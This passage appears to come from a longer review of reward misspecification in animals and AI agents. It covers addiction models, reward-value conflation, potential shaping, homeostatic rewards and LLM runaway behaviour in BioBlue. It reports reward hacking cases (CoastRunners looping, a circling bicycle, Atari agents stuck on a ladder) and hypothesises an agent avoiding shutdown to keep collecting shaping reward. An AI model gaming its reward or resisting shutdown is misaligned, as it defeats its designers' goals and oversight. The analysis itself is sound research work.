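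Jaffe and colleagues then looked at the seven rats that had responded most strongly to the first nicotine cue. These rats made 91% of their presses on the active lever for the first cue and 74% for the second, but the drop wasn't significant. In eight comparable rats trained with food, the share fell significantly, from 92% to 66%. With seven animals, a drop of 17 points can easily miss significance, so the result is poor evidence that blocking was absent. Redish later wrote that most of the rats showed normal blocking with nicotine and only the high responders did not, but the experiment found no significant blocking in the nicotine group as a whole.

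So the clearest tests count against the model as a general account of how animals learn about cocaine. Redish replies that most animals and people who take drugs never lose control of their use, and that runaway learning may occur only in the minority who do. Testing this would require identifying the vulnerable animals beforehand, using some measure other than the runaway learning itself.

The premise about dopamine is also incomplete. Manu (2025) notes in *Rethinking computational models of addiction* that dopamine-deficient mice still come to prefer cocaine. Redish never claimed that dopamine explains everything about addiction, but the finding means that a strong attraction to a drug isn't by itself a sign of a faulty dopamine signal.

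### Habits that overvalue what deliberation rejects

How much a rat seems to value cocaine depends on how experimenters measure it. When the number of lever presses required doubles with each dose, from one to two, four and so on, rats will press more times for cocaine than for saccharin. Yet when Serge Ahmed's laboratory offered the same rats a choice between the two, they reliably chose saccharin. Redish suggests that habit probably controls the repeated pressing and planning controls the choice, and that these two systems assign cocaine different values.

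*Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2013) shows how such a disagreement could arise. Keramati and Gutkin divide behaviour into levels, from an abstract plan such as brewing tea, through steps such as boiling water, down to single movements. Each level has its own estimate of an activity's value, and the lower levels learn partly from the estimates above them. They propose that in the brain this information travels along dopamine connections that link one region of the striatum to the next.

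A drug adds a bias D to the error at each level. The model has no floor, so each value settles at D above the value one level up. Natural rewards have no bias, so all levels come to agree about them. If there are four levels, the top level values a drug at 10, and the bias is an illustrative 4, the values settle at 10, 14, 18 and 22. If a punishment of 16 then follows the drug every time, they fall to −6, −2, 2 and 6. The person correctly judges that taking the drug is a mistake, but their habits still favour it. With food worth 10, the same punishment would bring every level to −6.

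Keramati and Gutkin assume that the level with the most reliable value estimate controls behavior. Abstract plans involve few steps, so their values become reliable first, but with long practice the detailed levels become more precise and take over. Early punishment therefore stops drug use before strong habits form, whereas late punishment may not. This agrees with experiments in which rats ignored punishment only after taking cocaine for a long time. Redish's model does not easily explain those experiments, because the floor keeps the error positive even if a severe punishment accompanies the first dose.

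The hierarchical model also allows for blocking, because learning stops once the error has fallen to zero. It fits recordings by Willuhn and colleagues from rats that took cocaine for three weeks. Cues for the drug soon triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum, which corresponds to the model's abstract levels. They triggered release in the dorsolateral striatum, which handles habits, only after extensive training. Damage to the ventral striatum prevented this later response from developing on the same side of the brain. Keramati and Gutkin predict that if a strong punishment then follows the cocaine, the cue will push dopamine below its normal level in the ventral region but not in the dorsolateral one. Each of their published curves comes from a single simulated animal, so the curves illustrate the mechanism but do not show how much its results vary.

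Not all drug-seeking is habitual. Redish gives the example of an addict who robs a shop to pay for drugs, which is unlikely to be a well-practised routine. Manu cites studies in which more severely dependent people chose drugs more often but still considered a reward's size, delay and required effort. She also reports that the brain circuits for goal-directed choice remain largely intact in addiction. So the model may explain why someone acts against their own judgement, but it doesn't cover people whose deliberation also favours the drug.

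### The Snake experiment

Behzadan, Yampolskiy and Munir (2018), in *Emergence of Addictive Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, aimed to extend Redish's model to artificial agents. They used the video game Snake, in which a snake moves around a grid eating seeds. Each seed makes the snake one cell longer, and the game ends if the snake hits a wall or itself. They added a "drug" fruit that gives k times the reward of a seed but lengthens the snake by u cells. The agents learnt by Q-learning, a form of temporal-difference learning that estimates a value for each action in each state.

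The grid had 64 cells and the snake began with a length of 4, which left 60 cells to fill. A seed gave 20 points. In the first experiment, the drug gave no reward and no growth. In the second, a drug gave 30 points (k = 1.5) and used up 4 cells (u = 4), or 7.5 points per cell. In the third, it gave 120 points (k = 6) and used up 8 cells (u = 8), or 15 points per cell. A snake that filled the grid by eating only seeds would score 1,200. By eating only drugs, it could score at most about 450 in the second experiment and 900 in the third.

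Behzadan and colleagues call behaviour addictive if it compulsively pursues short-term reward at the expense of the long-term total. They derive a condition that is enough to produce it, by asking when the extra reward from a drug outweighs the most that the agent could lose afterwards:

(k − 1)/γ > 60.

The derivation also requires k to be less than u, so that drugs use up space less profitably than seeds. The paper says the third experiment meets both conditions, but with γ at 0.9 the left-hand side of the first is (6 − 1)/0.9, or about 5.6. For the left-hand side to exceed 60, k would have to be more than 55. Since u must be larger still, a single drug would almost fill the grid. Agents could become addicted without meeting the condition, because it is sufficient but not necessary, but the experiment doesn't test the derivation.

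Agents in the first experiment scored significantly higher than those in the other two. The agents trained with rewarding drugs ate slightly more drugs than seeds, but the difference wasn't significant. A snake that ate whichever was nearer would do roughly the same, so this is no sign of a compulsion. Their lower scores also have simpler explanations than compulsion. A snake that grows by 4 or 8 cells at a time soon becomes hard to steer, and Behzadan and colleagues themselves suggest that the agents may have got stuck in a mediocre strategy that better exploration would improve.

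Discounting may also have contributed. The agents learnt with a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 per step, but the researchers scored them on the undiscounted total. A seed ten steps away therefore counted for only 35% of its value during learning. Even an agent that learnt perfectly might have taken a nearby drug that lowered its final score.

Above all, the drug in this game is just a larger reward. Learning can cancel all the error it produces, so its value should settle as a seed's does. The drug's points also count towards the score that the agents are supposed to maximise, so by that standard the reward function doesn't overstate the drug's value. The study does show that agents can do worse in a game that offers large immediate rewards with delayed harms. To test Redish's mechanism, researchers would have to apply the floored error whenever the snake ate a drug, and check whether the drug's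 value kept rising as the snake ate more.

### How this differs from wireheading

Behzadan and colleagues present their study as work on wireheading. The term recalls experiments from the 1950s, in which James Olds and Peter Milner found that animals would repeatedly trigger electrical stimulation of certain sites in their own brains, even when this meant forgoing many other rewards. In later studies, people with such electrodes didn't always find the most reinforcing stimulation the most pleasant. Behzadan and colleagues define wireheading as the pursuit of reward in ways that don't serve the system's long-term objectives, which would cover almost any reward hacking. The word is more often used in a narrower sense, for an agent taking control of its own reward signal.

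Suppose a robot discovers how to set its reward to 100 at every step. With γ at 0.9, temporal-difference learning settles on a value of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000 for doing so. The robot predicts its reward signal correctly, but the signal no longer has anything to do with its task. In Redish's model, the agent can overvalue the drug even when the reward signal is accurate, because the fault is in how it updates its estimates. Securing the reward signal against tampering would therefore stop the robot from doing this, but it wouldn't help an agent whose error has a floor. That agent would need a learning rule that lets its errors become negative again. Ordinary temporal-difference software already allows negative errors, so an artificial agent would have Redish's fault only if a programmer built it in, deliberately or by mistake, or if something altered the learning code.

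## Rewards that treat means as ends

An agent with a sound learning rule will still pursue the wrong things if its reward function overstates their value. This often happens because the function rewards progress towards a goal. A step such as a delivery robot's stop at its charging dock can have a high value because it helps the robot reach its goal, even if the stop brings no reward itself. If the function also rewards the step, the agent may get more reward by repeating it than by reaching the goal.

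Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, call this error conflation, because the proxy mixes up reward and value. They imagine an AI assistant that sees its user, Alice, choose vegetables over ice cream. Alice may enjoy vegetables more, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will cook them more often, when perhaps it should look for a healthier ice cream.

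### Mixing reward with value

A proxy r̂ conflates reward and value if it is a weighted average of the true reward r and the value V, apart from a positive scaling factor c and a constant k:

cr̂ + k = (1 − β)r + βV.

The weight β, called the degree of conflation, is above 0 and at most 1. At β = 0.1 the proxy is 90% reward and 10% value, and at β = 1 it scores each state by value alone.

V is the value of a state under the best policy. The agent in this model acts forever, so its total reward may grow without limit. Marklund and colleagues therefore judge a policy by its average reward per step. They define the value of a state as the total amount by which an agent starting there can expect its reward to exceed the best average. The definition allows for c and k because neither affects the ranking of policies here.

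### A three-state trap

Their example has three states:

- The common state has a reward of 0. An agent that tries to leave succeeds with probability ε at each step, so it waits 1/ε steps on average.
- The instrumental state comes next and has a reward of −1. The agent can stay there or move on.
- The terminal state has a large reward, M. The agent then returns to the common state.

Let M be 20 and ε be 0.01. A full round takes 102 steps on average, 100 of them in the common state. It earns 20 − 1 = 19, or about 0.19 per step, and no policy does better. The worst policy is to enter the instrumental state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

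Suppose the proxy gives a reward of p for the instrumental state and is otherwise correct. The agent averages p per step by staying there and (20 + p)/102 by going round. Staying yields more proxy reward once p exceeds 20/101, or about 0.198, so a p of just over 0.2 makes the agent stay forever, at a true average of −1. The proxy reward for the terminal state is still almost a hundred times higher than for the instrumental one, but the agent can collect the smaller reward at every step and the larger one only once every 102 steps.

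The same payment would do no harm if the terminal state were easier to revisit. When ε is 1/15, a round takes 17 steps and the best policy averages about 1.12. Staying is better only if p exceeds 20/16, or 1.25.

Conflation produces payments of this kind because the instrumental state is only one step from the terminal one. If the common state's value is set to 0, the values of the other two are 18.63 and 19.81 when ε is 0.01. Even a small share of 18.63 outweighs the cost of 1. The table shows what the agent does at different degrees of conflation:

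| Degree of conflation (β) | Proxy average for going round | Proxy average for staying | True average of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | −1.00 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 | −0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.37 | −1 |
| 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.96 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 18.63 | −1 |

The agent switches at a β of about 0.061, or about 0.126 if ε is 1/15. At that point the loss jumps from zero to its maximum, whereas a slight overstatement caused almost no loss when an agent divided ten units of effort between two activities with diminishing returns.

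Marklund and colleagues explain the jump geometrically. A policy determines what share of its time the agent spends in each state, and the possible combinations of shares form a triangle. Its corners are staying in the common state, staying in the instrumental state, and cycling through the states. The average reward is a weighted sum of the shares, so one of the corners is always best, and a small change in the weights can change which one. The triangle is very flat because the terminal state can take up at most about 1% of the agent's time, so a slight shift of the proxy towards value is enough to move the best policy to another corner.

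Their main theorem generalises this result within the example. For any fixed positive lower bound on the degree of conflation, however small, an agent that maximises the proxy will follow the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. The proof assumes that M is above 9/β² and ε is below β/3. For β = 0.1, these bounds are 900 and 0.033, which are much stricter than necessary, as the table shows. In a given environment, though, a small enough degree of conflation can be harmless. With M at 20, a β of 0.05 or less never traps the agent, because the instrumental state's proxy reward stays below zero.

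### How human choices produce conflation

Programmers can make a reward function treat means as ends when they add rewards for intermediate steps to speed up learning. The same problem can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices, because people choose with the future in mind. Someone choosing between two cars, for example, will consider how well each will age.

The usual learning method assumes that a person comparing two clips of behaviour goes only by the sum of the rewards in each. Marklund and colleagues suppose that the person also counts the value of the state in which the clip ends. Take two clips that begin in the same state s and last one step, one ending in state a and the other in state b. The person chooses the first with probability

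σ(r(s) + V(a) − r(s) − V(b)) = σ(V(a) − V(b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The learner assumes that this probability is σ(r̂(a) − r̂(b)). To fit the choices, it must make r̂(a) − r̂(b) equal to V(a) − V(b). If a chain of such comparisons links all the states, the learnt reward equals the value plus a constant, so β is 1.

In the three-state example, full conflation leads to the worst policy whenever M is greater than (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²). When ε is 0.01, this threshold is about 1.01. The terminal state is worth reaching only if M is above 1, so full conflation misleads the agent in almost every case where that state is worth reaching.

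The proof assumes unlimited data. With M at 20 and ε at 0.01, a person following this model would prefer remaining in the common state to entering the instrumental one about once in 120 million comparisons. No real set of choices could give a precise estimate of so large a gap in value. The agent would still be trapped, because the data would place the instrumental state's value far above the common state's and only a little below the terminal state's.

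Longer clips contain more of the rewards, so the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value. How closely people's choices follow this model is an empirical question. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Mark Ho and others, in which people who trained an agent with rewards and punishments often based their feedback on how good each action was compared with the best one available. Treating such feedback as ordinary reward may keep the agent in states that have no reward of their own.

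### When conflation does serious harm

Marklund and colleagues identify two features of the example that make conflation so harmful. States with high reward can't be visited often, and other states have high value and can be visited often but yield much less than the average reward. If the agent could return to the terminal state quickly, it would have little reason to stop just before it. If the instrumental state could be visited only once per round, the agent couldn't keep collecting the reward that conflation assigns to that state.

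They expect the same problem in more complex environments with both features, but their theorem covers only the three-state example. They also say their definition of conflation is probably too strict for real cases, because a learnt reward function is unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value. A general theorem would need a looser definition, which they leave to future work.

One hypothetical case is an AI therapist for patients with obsessive compulsive disorder. In exposure therapy, a therapist confronts the patient with a thought that triggers a compulsion, such as washing their hands, and asks them to resist it for a minute at first and for longer later. A reward function learnt from choices between therapy transcripts would probably reward short periods of resistance, since these lead to a cure. But a cured patient leaves, and the rewards stop. The AI might therefore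 get more reward by repeating the first exercise indefinitely. A company that noticed this could fix it, but the system might then repeat some other intermediate step instead.

If a designer wants an agent to shut down and uses a proxy that rewards each step towards shutdown, the agent may stay on so that it can keep taking those steps. Researchers usually worry that an agent will resist being switched off for a different reason, which is that it can achieve very little once it is off.

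### Agents that stopped at the means

Human players of the video game CoastRunners usually try to finish a boat race quickly. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route and nothing directly for progress. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on this score, which OpenAI had assumed would reflect the aim of finishing. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average scored about 20% more than human players. Hitting targets normally accompanies progress along the route, but the reappearing targets let the agent keep earning points without making progress.

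In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated cyclist to keep its balance and ride to a goal. In early experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. It earned reward on the part of each circle that took it towards the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

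The designers wrote the rewards in these two cases or took them from a game. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), agents learnt their rewards from comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. In most of the experiments, a program compared the clips using the game's true score. In some, human contractors compared them, with instructions to judge only what they could see in the clips.

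The contractors seem to have rewarded means anyway. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured clips in which the agent hit the ball over clips in which it scored. Dropping the ball was then sometimes worthwhile, because the agent got an easy hit when play restarted. In games that require exploration, the contractors favoured clips in which the agent seemed to explore in particular directions. Ibarz and colleagues report that this created "reward pits", where the agent repeated the same useless behaviour.

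These are the clearest signs that human choices can produce conflation in practice, but the evidence is limited. The comparison with the true score included only one run with human feedback, and 5% to 10% of the human labels were mistakes, which also lowered performance in some games. In Beamrider, human feedback led to better play than the program's labels did, probably because the contractors rewarded useful steps.

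In the game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent must use a ladder to reach a key. Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from their most successful run, stopped updating it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. In the conference version of their paper, Marklund and colleagues (2026) describe a video of the result, in which the predicted reward is high as the agent climbs and the agent then stays on the ladder. The agent can return to the top rung repeatedly but can't return to the goal after completing the level.

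This looks just like the three-state trap, but human foresight probably didn't cause it. The reward model appears to have learnt from the program's labels, which depended only on points scored. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to imprecise timing. Each label applies to a whole clip of 25 steps and doesn't show which steps earned the points, so some of the predicted reward can end up on the steps just before scoring. The proxy then rewards the agent for being about to succeed, as it would under conflation, but not for the reason Marklund and colleagues propose.

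A similar failure occurred in the detective game Private Eye, where the agent moved left and right below a suspect's window and sometimes jumped, but didn't catch the suspect. Marklund and colleagues regard this as a separate problem, in which the reward model rewards the agent for nearly catching the suspect.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent failures of this kind only when they stopped updating the reward model. When labelling continued during training, the new behaviour soon appeared in the clips being labelled and received low ratings, which removed the incentive. This remedy works if the people or programs doing the labelling can recognise that the behaviour is useless, which is easy in a game with a visible score.

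### Paying for progress without rewarding loops

Randløv and Alstrøm's cyclist could profit from circling because it gained reward for approaching the goal and never gave any back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, trace well-known failures like this to the form of the added reward. Their remedy is potential shaping, the addition of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for a step from s to s′. Without discounting, an agent that goes from A to B to C and back to A receives

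[Φ(B) − Φ(A)] + [Φ(C) − Φ(B)] + [Φ(A) − Φ(C)] = 0.

Each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so an agent earns nothing extra by going around a loop of any length. With discounting and bounded potentials, the added rewards over an infinite run sum to −Φ(start) whatever the agent does, so they give no policy an advantage over another.

Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a small version of the bicycle problem. Each step has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns 100. If the designer adds 3 for every step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back loses 1. Going forward and back therefore earns 1 each time, and an agent that repeats this for long enough will earn more than the goal is worth. If the designer instead adds the change in a potential that rises by 3 with each step forward,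 a step back loses 4. Going forward and back then loses 2, as it did before the designer added anything.

The method also works in the three-state example, where a bonus of 0.2 for being in the instrumental state trapped the agent. If the potentials of the common, instrumental and terminal states are 0, 18 and 20, the agent receives an extra 18 on entering the instrumental state and an extra 2 on entering the terminal one, then loses 20 on returning to the common state. Staying in the instrumental state doesn't change the potential, so the agent receives the true reward of −1 for each step there. The bonus of 18 for entering that state is much larger than 0.2, but it doesn't change which policy is best because the agent later loses it.

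*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. A flat bonus for a useful step can still be safe in a particular environment, as a bonus of 1 is in the three-state example when ε is 1/15, but the designer has to check each case.

A good potential approximates the value function. For a grid in which each move succeeds 80% of the time, Ng and colleagues divided the distance to the goal by 0.8 to get roughly the number of moves still needed, and used the negative of that number as the potential. If the potential equals the true value, every state's value under the best policy becomes zero, and the agent has very little left to learn.

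Designers can therefore use their knowledge of what leads to what, as long as they encode it in the potential. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proves that several reinforcement learning algorithms make the same updates whether they receive the shaping rewards or start with the potential as their initial value estimate. The potential serves as a first guess, which the agent corrects if experience contradicts it. The agent can't correct a reward this way, because it uses reward to correct its estimates.

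Rewarding an action's advantage works for a similar reason. The advantage is the value of taking the action minus the value of the state in which the agent takes it, so the best action scores zero and worse actions score below zero. In the three-state example, staying in the instrumental state has an advantage of about −1.19, so the agent moves on. Marklund and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Knox and others, which found that using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policies, but that agents did poorly in a set of tasks when the learnt reward only approximated it.

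Potential shaping guarantees that the added rewards don't change which policy is best, but it hasn't replaced simpler bonuses. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) notes that most successful work on robots rewards intermediate behaviour directly, without this guarantee. In its tests on a simulated running humanoid, potential shaping sped up learning only marginally, though the results depended less on the size of the added rewards. Designers may care less about the guarantee than about whether the robot learns to run at all.

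### Why a limited agent may need rewards for means

In their standard textbook on reinforcement learning, Sutton and Barto advise against using rewards to tell an agent how to reach its goal. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) argue for doing so in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* They distinguish an agent's reward function from a fitness function, which scores its whole life by the designer's standard or, for an animal, by reproductive success. The optimal reward function gives a particular agent the highest expected fitness across the environments it might face. An agent with unlimited experience could learn the best behaviour from fitness alone, but one with a short life may do better if its rewards include some of what it would otherwise have to discover.

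In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated animal lived for 75,000 steps on a grid of 36 squares, with food in one corner and water in another. Eating relieved its hunger for one step and added 1 to its fitness. Drinking added nothing, but a thirsty animal couldn't eat, and thirst returned with a probability of 0.1 at each step. The corners varied between lives, so each animal had to learn where to go. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, which assigned different amounts to the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

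Many of these functions produced fitter animals than the best function that rewarded only eating. All of those that did so penalised thirst, although thirst has no direct effect on fitness. The best one gave the following rewards:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The difference of 0.04 between the two hungry states was enough to teach the animal to drink. Only a narrow range of penalties around this figure helped. Some other reward functions made not being thirsty so rewarding that the animals drank far more often and didn't eat enough. The experiment therefore supports both sides, since a small reward for a means raised fitness and a larger one made the animals pursue water excessively.

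A second experiment rewarded opening boxes. In one version, the boxes held no food for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life, so nothing the animal did then could increase its fitness. The best of about 54,000 reward functions made hunger slightly less unpleasant when a box was half open. Animals with this function learnt to open boxes before they held food, so they could exploit the food as soon as it appeared. Animals rewarded only for eating had to start learning at that point. Marklund and colleagues accept that evolved rewards often work this way, and mention the common explanation that desires for food and play are hard-wired although they serve genetic fitness only indirectly.

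Later work applied the idea to the design of artificial agents. Sorg, Singh and Lewis, in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, state that the designer of a limited agent can benefit from giving it goals that differ from the designer's own. Bratman, Singh and colleagues, in *Strong Mitigation*, describe earlier results as "weak mitigation" of limited computing resources, meaning that better reward functions exist. Finding one can take a lot of computation. Singh and colleagues simulated animals' lives under thousands of reward functions and scored each life by its true fitness. A designer who could measure the true reward that easily would have much less need for a proxy.

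The two sides make different assumptions about the agent. Marklund and colleagues study an agent that maximises its proxy perfectly and so exploits any flaw in it. Singh and colleagues study learners that may never discover why water matters. The argument from Singh and colleagues holds when experience is scarce and the designer can test the reward function against the true standard. The warning from Marklund and colleagues applies when the agent optimises well and can collect the reward for a means repeatedly.

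For a task that repeats, a designer can check for the trap by comparing the reward per step that the agent would earn by lingering at the means with the reward per step it would earn by completing the task. Singh and colleagues' best reward function passes this check because a hungry animal that stays by the water earns −0.01 per step, while one that eats earns at least 0.5 each time. The three-state proxy fails if lingering earns more than 0.198 per step.

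A reward function that works for one agent may fail for another, because the best reward function depends on both the learner and the environment. A less capable learner might pick up a bonus on its way to the goal without ever discovering that it could stay and collect the bonus again. A more capable agent trained on the same rewards may discover this and collect the bonus repeatedly.

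## Rewards that do not diminish with possession

A reward can be right for the first unit of an object and too high for every later one. A thirsty person's tenth glass of water does them less good than the first, but a reward function that gives the same reward for every glass gives an agent no reason to stop drinking. The agent may learn perfectly, but the reward function fails to account for how much the agent has already had. This differs from Redish's model of addiction, in which the learnt value climbs while the reward stays correct.

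### Linear and diminishing rewards

Suppose an agent has ten units of effort. Each unit earns a true reward of 1.0 on the object and 1.1 anywhere else, however many units the agent has already spent there. The agent does best by spending all ten units elsewhere, which earns 11. If a proxy pays 1.2 per unit for the object, the agent spends all ten units on the object and earns a true reward of 10, a loss of 9%. If the proxy paid 1.09 instead, the agent would still spend all its effort elsewhere.

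Diminishing returns reduce this effect, as they did when an agent split its effort between two activities. If x units spent on the object earned √x and the other 10 − x units earned 1.1√(10 − x) elsewhere, the same 20% exaggeration would reduce the true reward by only 0.4%.

The protection disappears if the true reward diminishes and the proxy doesn't. Suppose the nth unit of effort spent on the object earns 2/n (2 for the first, 1 for the second, 0.67 for the third), while effort elsewhere still earns 1.1 per unit. The agent should spend one unit on the object and nine elsewhere, for a total of 11.9. A proxy that assigns 2 to every unit spent on the object is correct about the first, but it leads the agent to spend all ten there and earn 5.9, about half of what it could have earned.

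A designer who checked the proxy on each unit separately would miss the fault. The proxy, rescaled with zero units as the baseline and one unit as the reference, matches the true reward at both points. For ten units, however, the proxy reward is 10 and the true reward is 2.9.

Some goods are worth having only in combination. A second left shoe is nearly worthless to someone with no right shoe, yet a reward that counts shoes treats ten left shoes as equal to five pairs. Adding up rewards this way is correct only for goods that can fully replace one another.

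### Reward as the reduction of a need

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, build the idea of "enough" into the definition of reward. Homeostasis is the body's regulation of quantities such as temperature and blood sugar within a narrow range. In a summary of the theory, *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* describes a space with one dimension for each regulated quantity. The animal's condition at any moment is a point in this space, and the condition its body needs is another, called the set point. The drive is the distance between the two points. An outcome's reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

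reward = drive before − drive after.

Overshooting therefore costs reward, because it takes the animal away from the set point again. If the drive is the square of the distance, the reward for each unit also diminishes on the way there. The table shows this for an animal that starts five units of food short:

| Unit eaten | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 25 | 16 | 9 |
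| 2nd | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| 4th | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| 5th | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6th | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 10th | 16 | 25 | −9 |

Five units give a total reward of 25, and ten units give a total of zero because the animal ends as far from its set point as it began. A proxy that assigned a reward of 9 to every unit would be correct for the first unit but would give a total of 90 for ten.

Keramati and Gutkin prove that seeking rewards of this kind is equivalent to keeping the body stable. A short calculation shows why discounting matters here. If Dₜ is the drive at step t, the discounted rewards add up to

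D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …).

The agent can't change D₀, its drive at the start, so it gets the most reward by keeping all later drives small. Without discounting, γ is 1 and the second term vanishes, so only the first and last drives count. The agent then loses nothing by staying hungry for years and eating at the end.

The formula also gives an agent no incentive to starve itself in order to enjoy a meal. Letting its drive rise from 0 to 25 reduces its reward by 25, and eating one step later adds back only 25γ, or 22.5 if γ is 0.9. As with potential shaping, leaving a state and returning to it never produces a net gain in reward.

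*Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* applies the theory to salt. A very salty solution takes a rat with normal sodium levels past its set point, so the reward is negative, but it brings a depleted rat closer to its set point, so the reward is positive. The κ model needed a special additive version to produce this reversal. But the reward formula alone doesn't explain why depleted rats approached the salt lever before they had tasted salt in that state, because their learnt values came from earlier experience. *Modeling the effects of motivation on choice and learning* extends the theory to cover how the brain adjusts learnt values to the body's state.

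Homeostatic rewards can still overstate an object's value if the designer chooses too high a set point. If the animal in the table needs five units but its reward function has a set point of eight, it eats three too many and ends with a true drive of 9. This error is limited, unlike that of a reward with no set point, but it persists because the agent has a reason to raise the level again each time someone brings it back to five.

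### Habituation and comparison

A reward can also shrink with possession because the agent gets used to what it has. This gives the agent a reason to look for something better, whereas an agent whose need is met can stop.

In *The pursuit of happiness*, Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022) asked why people habituate and compare themselves with others if doing so makes them unhappy. They simulated reinforcement learning agents whose reward combined the task's own reward with comparisons of that reward to the agent's expectations and to some other standard, such as an aspiration level. These agents were less "happy" than agents that received only the task's reward, but they learnt faster and did better at the task because the comparisons encouraged exploration. Comparison with expectations helped most where rewards were rare or the environment changed.

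Subtracting an aspiration level from rewards can encourage exploration. For example, an agent chooses between option A, worth 0.5, and option B, worth 1. It starts with an estimate of 0 for both and always picks the option with the higher estimate. If it happens to try A first, A's estimate rises above 0 and the agent never tries B. With an aspiration level of 0.8 subtracted from every reward, A yields −0.3, so its estimate falls below 0 and the agent tries B. B yields 0.2, so the agent stays with it.

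Dubey and colleagues also found that comparison made agents perform poorly when nothing kept it in check and when they had too many similar options. In the simple case, an aspiration of 2 would make every option disappointing. This does little harm with two options, but with a thousand, each worth between 0.9 and 1, the agent would try them all for a gain of at most 0.1 per step. If its aspiration also rose with each success, no result would satisfy it for long.

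In a task that never ends, subtracting a fixed amount from every reward leaves the best policy unchanged, so an aspiration level of this kind needn't overstate anything. It helps because the learner is limited, as with the penalty for thirst in the experiments by Singh and colleagues. The lower "happiness" is partly arithmetic, because subtracting a positive standard reduces the reward the agent registers for the same result. The simulations show that dissatisfaction can be useful to a learner, but they can't show that people evolved it for this reason.

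### Language models with correct rewards

A correctly diminishing reward prevents excess only if the agent responds to it. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this with two small language models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. Each model did ten 100-step trials of each task. At every step, the model received the rules, the current state and the full history of its actions and rewards, and replied with one or two whole numbers. The rewards appeared only as text in the prompt and were not used to train the models.

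In the homeostasis task, each of the two models had to keep a level near a target while random changes lowered it by 1 per step on average. Each unit the model consumed added 1 to the level and earned 1 point. Whenever the level was more than 10 away from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Both models usually managed the level well.

They did much worse with two independent levels. In one trial, GPT-4o mini behaved sensibly for 41 steps, then kept adding to the second level until it was over 200 above the target. In another, the model consumed 15 units, then 20, then 25, and continued in this way with a few interruptions until it reached 325 at step 99. By then the level was 10,984 above the target, so the model gained 325 points on that step and lost 109,840. Claude 3.5 Haiku also drove one level far above its target in some trials, and in one of them it used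 almost only the numbers 0 and 7.

Another task tested diminishing returns. The model divided up to 10 units per step between two stocks, which started at 110 and 120. The reward for each stock grew with the logarithm of its total, and the model lost points if the totals drifted apart. In one trial, Claude 3.5 Haiku divided the units fairly evenly at first, but from step 11 it put all 10 into the first stock. The stocks finished at 1,076 and 154. By the paper's formula, this harvest earned about 254 points, while an even finish would have earned about 337. The penalty for imbalance on the last step alone was 460 points, more than the whole harvest earned.

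In a third task, the models harvested potatoes that regrew faster when more remained, and they sometimes took too many and sometimes too few. Claude 3.5 Haiku harvested too many and slowed the regrowth. In one trial, GPT-4o mini let the stock reach its maximum of 20 and then harvested 2, 3 and 4 potatoes in rotation, although under the regrowth formula it could have taken 5 at every step.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose publish no failure rates. They say that some trials succeeded throughout, and they describe the failures from a manual reading of the logs. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in an accompanying post, *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, that averages would hide failures that began at different steps or affected different objectives. This is a good reason not to average the trials' trajectories, but one could still count the trials in which a level rose,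 say, 50 above its target. Even then, ten trials would give only a rough estimate, since five failures would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 19% to 81%.

The paper presents its results as evidence about behaviour, not its causes. One hypothesis is that the models copy patterns in their own recent actions. Another is that they fall back on maximising when uncertain. A third is that developers train models on weighted sums of objectives such as helpfulness and harmlessness, which can make it best to pursue one objective and neglect the other. The abstract of a later version of *BioBlue* favours the copying hypothesis but does not explain why the runaway behaviour appears only when there are several objectives.

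The trial with accelerating consumption fits copying better than maximising. The task set no upper limit on consumption, so a model trying to maximise it could have answered with a million immediately. GPT-4o mini instead added 5 at a time, which looks like continuing a number series. If copying is the cause, the model did not overvalue the resource, and a better reward function might not help.

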